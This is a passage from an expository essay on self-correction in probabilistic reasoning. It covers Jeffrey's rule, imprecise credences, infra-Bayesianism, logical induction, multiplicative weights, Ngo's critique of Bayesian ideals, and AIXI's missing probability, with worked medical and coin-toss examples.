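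A doctor who had conditionalized on "the result is positive" couldn't do this, because her credence in that proposition would be stuck at 1. Even a Bayesian who follows Cromwell's rule becomes certain of whatever she takes as evidence, so if she misreads a report, she can't correct the misreading by further updating.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine the 0.8, which depends on how the smudge looks and how good she is at reading smudges. It also assumes that her credence in type A given each result stays the same. That would be wrong if the smudge suggested that the laboratory was careless.

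A Bayesian can imitate the rule by conditionalizing on "the report looks like this". The doctor's odds on a positive result went from 0.48 : 0.52 to 0.8 : 0.2, so such a report must be about 4.3 times as likely after a positive result as after a negative one. With that figure, ordinary conditionalization also gives 0.62. But she would have needed credences in advance about every way a report might look, including ways she couldn't describe.

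Ngo presents a more permissive form of radical probabilism, in which an agent may switch at any time to any credences that obey the probability laws, whether or not it has observed anything. The only other constraint is that each credence must eventually settle down, because a bookmaker could keep profiting from an agent whose credence swung back and forth forever. This allows the doctor to change her mind by thinking about how much she would dislike a numb hand, but it also allows a doctor's credence in type A to jump from 0.4 to 0.9 because she is in a good mood. Such an agent may correct its mistakes, but the theory doesn't require it to.

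### A range of credences

An agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions and conditionalizes each of them on new evidence. Suppose the doctor's credence in type A ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. A positive test raises the bottom of the range to 0.75 and the top to about 0.95.

She also needs a rule for choosing when a treatment's value is a range. Before the test, the operation is worth between 48 and 76, and the drug is worth 60. If she judges each treatment by its lowest value, she prescribes the drug. The philosopher Isaac Levi would let her choose any treatment that is best according to at least one function in her set, so she could choose either. After the test, the operation is worth at least 72.5, so she would choose it under both rules.

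A range suits a doctor who has seen too few of these tumours to justify 0.4 over 0.5, but it can also stop her from learning. Suppose she tries to be completely open-minded about whether a surgeon overestimates his results, so her set includes every credence strictly between 0 and 1. She then sees the ten batches of records, which together are 59,000 times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. A credence that started at one in a billion rises only to 0.00006, and others started lower still, so her range still covers everything between 0 and 1. No amount of evidence of this kind will narrow it, even though every function in her set follows Cromwell's rule.

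Evidence can even widen a range of credences, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the doctor's credence in type A ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and a colleague who knows the type tosses a fair coin out of her sight. He will say "match" if the coin landed heads and the tumour is type A, or if it landed tails and the tumour is type B. Otherwise he will say "no match". Before he speaks, her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If he says "match", each function's credence in heads becomes its credence in type A, so her credence in heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If he says "no match", each function's credence in heads becomes its credence in type B, which gives the same range. She knows before he speaks that either answer will replace her precise credence in heads with this range.

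This can cost her money. A ticket that pays $1 on heads and costs $0.40 is worth $0.50 to her now, so she expects to gain $0.10 by buying it. If she waits until he has spoken and uses the worst-case rule, the ticket is worth only $0.10 to her and she turns it down. If she could buy the ticket only after he spoke, she would pay up to $0.10 to avoid hearing him.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning and decision based on sets like these. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy define an imprecise belief as a closed, convex set Ψ of probability distributions. (A convex set includes every mixture of its members.) The expected value of a quantity *f* is the lowest that any member gives:

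E_Ψ[*f*] = min E_μ[*f*], over all μ in Ψ.

An agent that plans for the worst case can avoid the trouble with the coin if it chooses a complete plan before the colleague speaks. Every function in the doctor's set gives heads an overall probability of 0.5, so buying the ticket whatever he says is worth $0.10 on all of them. Buying it only if he says "match" could be worth as little as −$0.15. So she plans to buy it either way and has no reason to avoid listening. But she then has to carry out the plan even though the ticket looks like a bad buy on her credences after hearing him.

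Committing to an early plan can be dangerous. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* discusses updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps the commitments that an earlier version of itself would have made. In some versions, it also uses that earlier self's beliefs about mathematics. Such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because of an early mathematical mistake. According to the essay, reasonable priors should come to agree in practice, but that doesn't help an agent that won't act on what it has learned since.

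Infra-Bayesianism is most useful for self-correction when the agent can't describe the world completely. The agent that thought a fair coin's chance of heads must be either 1/4 or 3/4 kept becoming certain of falsehoods. An infra-Bayesian agent could start with the single hypothesis that the chance of heads on each toss is between 1/4 and 3/4, which is true. It would never become certain of a falsehood about the coin. But it would value a ticket that pays $1 on heads at only $0.25, so it would turn down the ticket at $0.40 even though the ticket is worth $0.50.

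An agent can also learn which of several incomplete hypotheses to rely on. Suppose a hospital considers two hypotheses, that a drug cures at least 50% of patients on any day and that an operation cures at least 70%. Both are true, and the operation's cure rate varies between 70% and 90% for reasons nobody can model. Appel and Kosoy look for learners with low regret against every hypothesis. Regret is how far the agent falls short of what a hypothesis guarantees for the best action. A hospital that learned this way would eventually cure at least about 70% of its patients without modeling the variation.

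*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves an upper bound on the total regret of agents that choose repeatedly from the same options. The bound grows roughly as √*N*, where *N* is the number of choices, so with a hundred times as many choices it is about ten times as large in total and a tenth as large per choice. The algorithm requires *N* to be set in advance, and the bound covers average regret, so it doesn't rule out higher regret in an unlucky run. The bound may also be too loose, since in one special case it contains the square of the problem's dimension, while an earlier bound contains only the dimension.

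These agents can try a bad option and recover, whereas Leike and Hutter's agent believed it could not recover. Planning for the worst case would make that problem worse, because the agent would stop experimenting even if hell were only one of the possibilities it considered. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage in worst cases, which isn't evidence that infra-Bayesian agents do better in ordinary conditions.

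### Prices for mathematical claims

To obey the probability laws, the student who was unsure whether 17 × 24 is 408 would have to be certain of the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes room for doubts like hers by requiring credences to obey the laws only in the limit, as thinking time grows without end. Its example is a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. You may know exactly what program the computer runs and still be unsure what it will print, and you can become surer just by thinking.

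Their reasoner acts as a market. Each day it sets prices for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of $0.30 represents a credence of 0.3. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. ("Efficient" means that the trader's running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.)

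Suppose an efficient program produces one theorem a day, each of which takes years to prove, and the reasoner keeps pricing them at $0.70. A trader can buy a share in one, wait for the proof, collect a $0.30 profit, and repeat this forever. To prevent this, a logical inductor has to learn to price such sentences close to $1 long before the proofs arrive. A trader could also make $0.20 each time by buying low and selling high if the price of one sentence kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, so the price of every sentence must converge.

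Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner can exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into a single firm in which traders later in the list have less influence. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the firm can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees it will find some. The firm's total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

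Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed theirs so that a computer can run it and it resists exploitation, then showed that it has the other ten properties. For example, the price of a sentence approaches $1 only if the sentence is provable, and $0 only if it is disprovable. If there is no quick way to predict the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches $0.10 as *n* grows.

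A logical inductor can also have sensible credences about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues' shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that your credence in this very claim will be below 0.8 at ten tomorrow morning. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. A logical inductor's prices for sentences like this approach 0.8. (Caie's argument against the probability laws used a similar puzzle.) A logical inductor breaks the probability laws at any given time, but by less and less. It also learns to expect no net change in its own prices, so it approximately satisfies a version of the martingale condition.

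This is a demanding kind of self-correction, because any pattern in a logical inductor's errors that an efficient program could find and profit from without limit has to fade, even if the reasoner began with no hypothesis about it. But all these guarantees concern the long run, and the prices could be absurd for any finite time. No program can work out how long to wait for the price of any given theorem to get close to 1. If one could, you could find out whether any sentence was provable by waiting that long and checking its price, and no computer can do that for every sentence. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

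### Following the best adviser

In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one speaker complains that Bayesian epistemology ignores the limits of computation. The speaker would rather ask about algorithms than about how one should think. A good example is the multiplicative-weights rule, which computer scientists use to learn from *K* advisers.

Each adviser starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the learner follows an adviser chosen at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. It then finds out each adviser's loss, a number from 0 to 1, and multiplies that adviser's weight by *e* to the power −η × loss, where η is a constant called the learning rate. After *T* rounds, the learner's expected total loss is larger than the best adviser's by at most

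(ln *K*)/η + η*T*/8.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at *K*. It can't end below the best adviser's weight, which is *e* to the power −η*L*\*, where *L*\* is that adviser's total loss. In a round where the learner's expected loss is ℓ, the total weight is multiplied by at most *e* to the power (−ηℓ + η²/8). So if the learner's expected total loss over *T* rounds is *L*, the total weight ends no higher than *K* times *e* to the power (−η*L* + η²*T*/8). Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives the bound.

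With the best choice of η, the bound becomes √(*T* ln *K* / 2). For ten advisers, this is about 34 over 1,000 rounds and 339 over 100,000, so the bound on average regret falls from 0.034 per round to 0.0034. The bound holds wherever the losses come from, even if an enemy chooses them after studying the algorithm, as long as he can't predict its random choices.

The rule can beat a Bayesian who starts with the same hypotheses. Suppose a surgeon's operations succeed 90% of the time, but a doctor assumes that each operation's chance of success is either 99.99% or 45%. She gives the two hypotheses equal credence and watches 100 operations, ten of which fail. Ten failures are so improbable if the chance of success is 99.99% that she now favors 45% by about 1.6 million to 1. She therefore predicts that the next operation will fail, and if she keeps predicting failure, she will be wrong about 90%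 of the time.

A learner using multiplicative weights can treat the two hypotheses as advisers, one that always predicts success and one that always predicts failure. Over the same 100 operations, the first makes 10 mistakes and the second makes 90. The learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 10 + √(100 × ln 2 / 2), or about 16. The Bayesian would also do well if she added the hypothesis that the surgeon succeeds 90% of the time, but the learner doesn't need that hypothesis.

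The guarantee is only relative to the advisers, so if they are all bad, the learner will be too. This version of the rule also requires the learner to know what each adviser would have lost, and a hospital that never operates doesn't find out how well its operations would have gone. Other versions work without this information, but their bounds are weaker. The proof also compares the learner with the advisers on the same sequence of losses, so low regret in this sense would offer little reassurance if one bad choice could ruin everything that came later.

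### Ngo's case against the ideal

Someone can accept all of this and still use Bayesian statistics simply because it often works. Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* disputes the further claim that Bayesian reasoning is an ideal that should guide how we think about less capable reasoners. Ngo compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. If the table contained the best action for every situation that could arise in the next million years, Blockhead would act like a superintelligence, but nobody could learn how to reason by studying it.

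An ideal Bayesian has to consider every way the universe could be and work out how each one would develop up to the present. Ngo thinks this is a different kind of activity from thinking, even if the two would give the same answers with unlimited computing power.

Ngo also doubts that "be more Bayesian" is useful advice. In a dialogue, he has Alice try to follow it literally. An ideal Bayesian has already taken its old evidence fully into account, so Alice proposes to stop learning from hers. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she wonders whether to think up as many hypotheses about evil demons and simulations as she can. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing by making predictions before it sees the evidence, so she suggests skipping them. Bob the Bayesian sensibly rejects all this, but his reasons come from common sense about limited and biased reasoners. Ngo would rather judge each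 piece of advice on its own merits than rely on a theory about unlimited reasoners.

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo treats Bayesianism as a special case, for situations in which a reasoner has already thought of all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true. Most scientific work consists of constructing the hypotheses. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and each bit rules out half the possibilities. Ngo argues that if everyone with a PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one bit toward a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would have found the theory many times over. (A hundred bits would pick out one theory from about 10³⁰.)

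Ngo adds that a model can be partly true. The Earth isn't exactly a sphere, but a spherical model is much closer to the truth than a flat one. He would give models degrees of truth, though he admits that he can't define them. The first commenter answers that a Bayesian can interpret each claim within a large model that also covers context and what the speaker meant. In the commenter's view, Bayesianism offers almost no guidance on building such models but doesn't hinder it. This is a good answer about vague language, but the commenter concedes most of what Ngo says about science.

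### The reply from approximation

Ngo quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that whatever approximation a limited reasoner uses, Bayesian probability theory can explain both its successes and its failures. One of Ngo's readers compares the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. The equations for a Carnot engine don't improve a car by themselves, but a good engine designer should know them. Another reader points out that scientists often learn from limits that nothing real reaches, as when they treat a gas as if it had infinitely many particles. A third replies that such limits aren't always informative, since the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical.

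Another comment describes a case where the Bayesian ideal helped. The commenter was working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker and realized that its tangled code was combining a prior with evidence. Two exponents in the formula had different values, which made no sense in Bayesian terms. Engineers had chosen the values because they gave better test results, but some of the test data was also in the training data. After the team fixed the test and made the exponents equal, the checker improved.

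But the exponents still differed from 1, the value Bayes' rule requires, because other values worked better. An exponent on the evidence has the same effect as the learning rate in the multiplicative-weights rule. If each adviser is a hypothesis, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then a learning rate of 1 multiplies its weight by that probability, which is Bayes' rule. (Such losses can be greater than 1, so the earlier bound doesn't apply to them.) The other methods have Bayesian special cases too. Jeffrey's rule is the same as conditionalization when the evidence is certain, and an imprecise credence with one member is an ordinary credence.

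These connections don't show that the methods succeed because they resemble Bayes. In the surgeon's case, the learner did well by favoring the adviser whose hypothesis the Bayesian had rejected. A defender of the ideal can still explain why the learner did well by using a better prior, one that includes a 90% chance of success, but the defender holds that prior, and the learner may not. Yudkowsky's claim could be true of a learner with no prior, so it doesn't show that the learner needs one.

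### AIXI's missing probability

The reply from approximation also assumes that we know which agents count as ideal Bayesians. Recent work has made it less clear whether even AIXI, which seems an obvious example, is one. Some programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.4 to seeing a 0 and 0.3 to seeing a 1, so 0.3 is missing.

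Researchers have usually treated the missing 0.3 as the probability that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has an imprecise credence, in which the probability of a 0 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. They evaluate the agent's prospects with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution consistent with that credence.

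If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, this worst case gives AIXI the same value as the usual formula. The worst way to fill in a missing future is with rewards of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. So the agent can be described either as an ordinary Bayesian that might die or as a worst-case planner with imprecise credences.

When 0 is not a possible reward, the best action can depend on whether missing probability means death or ignorance. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with a missing probability of one half. The rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the smaller reward is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the larger reward is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possible future still gives a reward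 of 1 at every step, so always choosing the larger reward is worth 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter find that treating the missing probability as ignorance can make the agent's values easier for a computer to approximate. They acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify planning for the worst, and suggest there might be a principled way to make the probabilities add up to 1 instead. Until somebody finds one, calling an agent approximately Bayesian because it approximates AIXI doesn't settle what it should do about the missing probability.

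### What "approximately Bayesian" rules out

A learner might count as approximately Bayesian if it acts as some Bayesian would. Wald's theorem implies that this test rules out very little in simple settings, and even the nurse who follows a written rule would pass it. Or a learner might count if it eventually reaches the same answers as a Bayesian, but almost any method that finds the truth would pass that test. For example, after 100 tosses of a coin, someone who just counts the heads will give almost the same estimate as a Bayesian who began by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely.

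The phrase rules out much more if we specify the prior, the hypotheses and how close the learner has to come. The language models that changed their odds too little would fail, but so would the learner that followed the better adviser on the surgeon, because it made good predictions from a bad list of hypotheses. A standard this strict is useful when we trust the list, but an agent that might be wrong about itself in ways it hasn't thought of can't fully trust its own list.

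A more promising requirement between these extremes is that an agent should not keep making errors in a pattern it could detect with the evidence and computing power it has. The programming agents whose confidence fell during almost every task seem to violate this requirement. Logical inductors satisfy a version of it in the long run. The multiplicative-weights learner satisfies a more limited version, because it can't keep doing much worse than the best adviser on its list. A Bayesian with a bad prior may violate the requirement while conditionalizing perfectly, as the doctor did when she kept predicting that the surgeon would fail.

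This requirement captures most of what is wrong with a dogmatic estimator, and an agent can meet it without a prior over its own faults. But it applies only where there is a standard for what counts as an error. The multiplicative-weights rule needs losses, an infra-Bayesian agent needs rewards, and a logical inductor needs a theorem prover to settle its bets. The steel producer, which measures success in tonnes of steel, could use any of these methods to improve its forecasts, but none of them would give it a reason to measure success differently.
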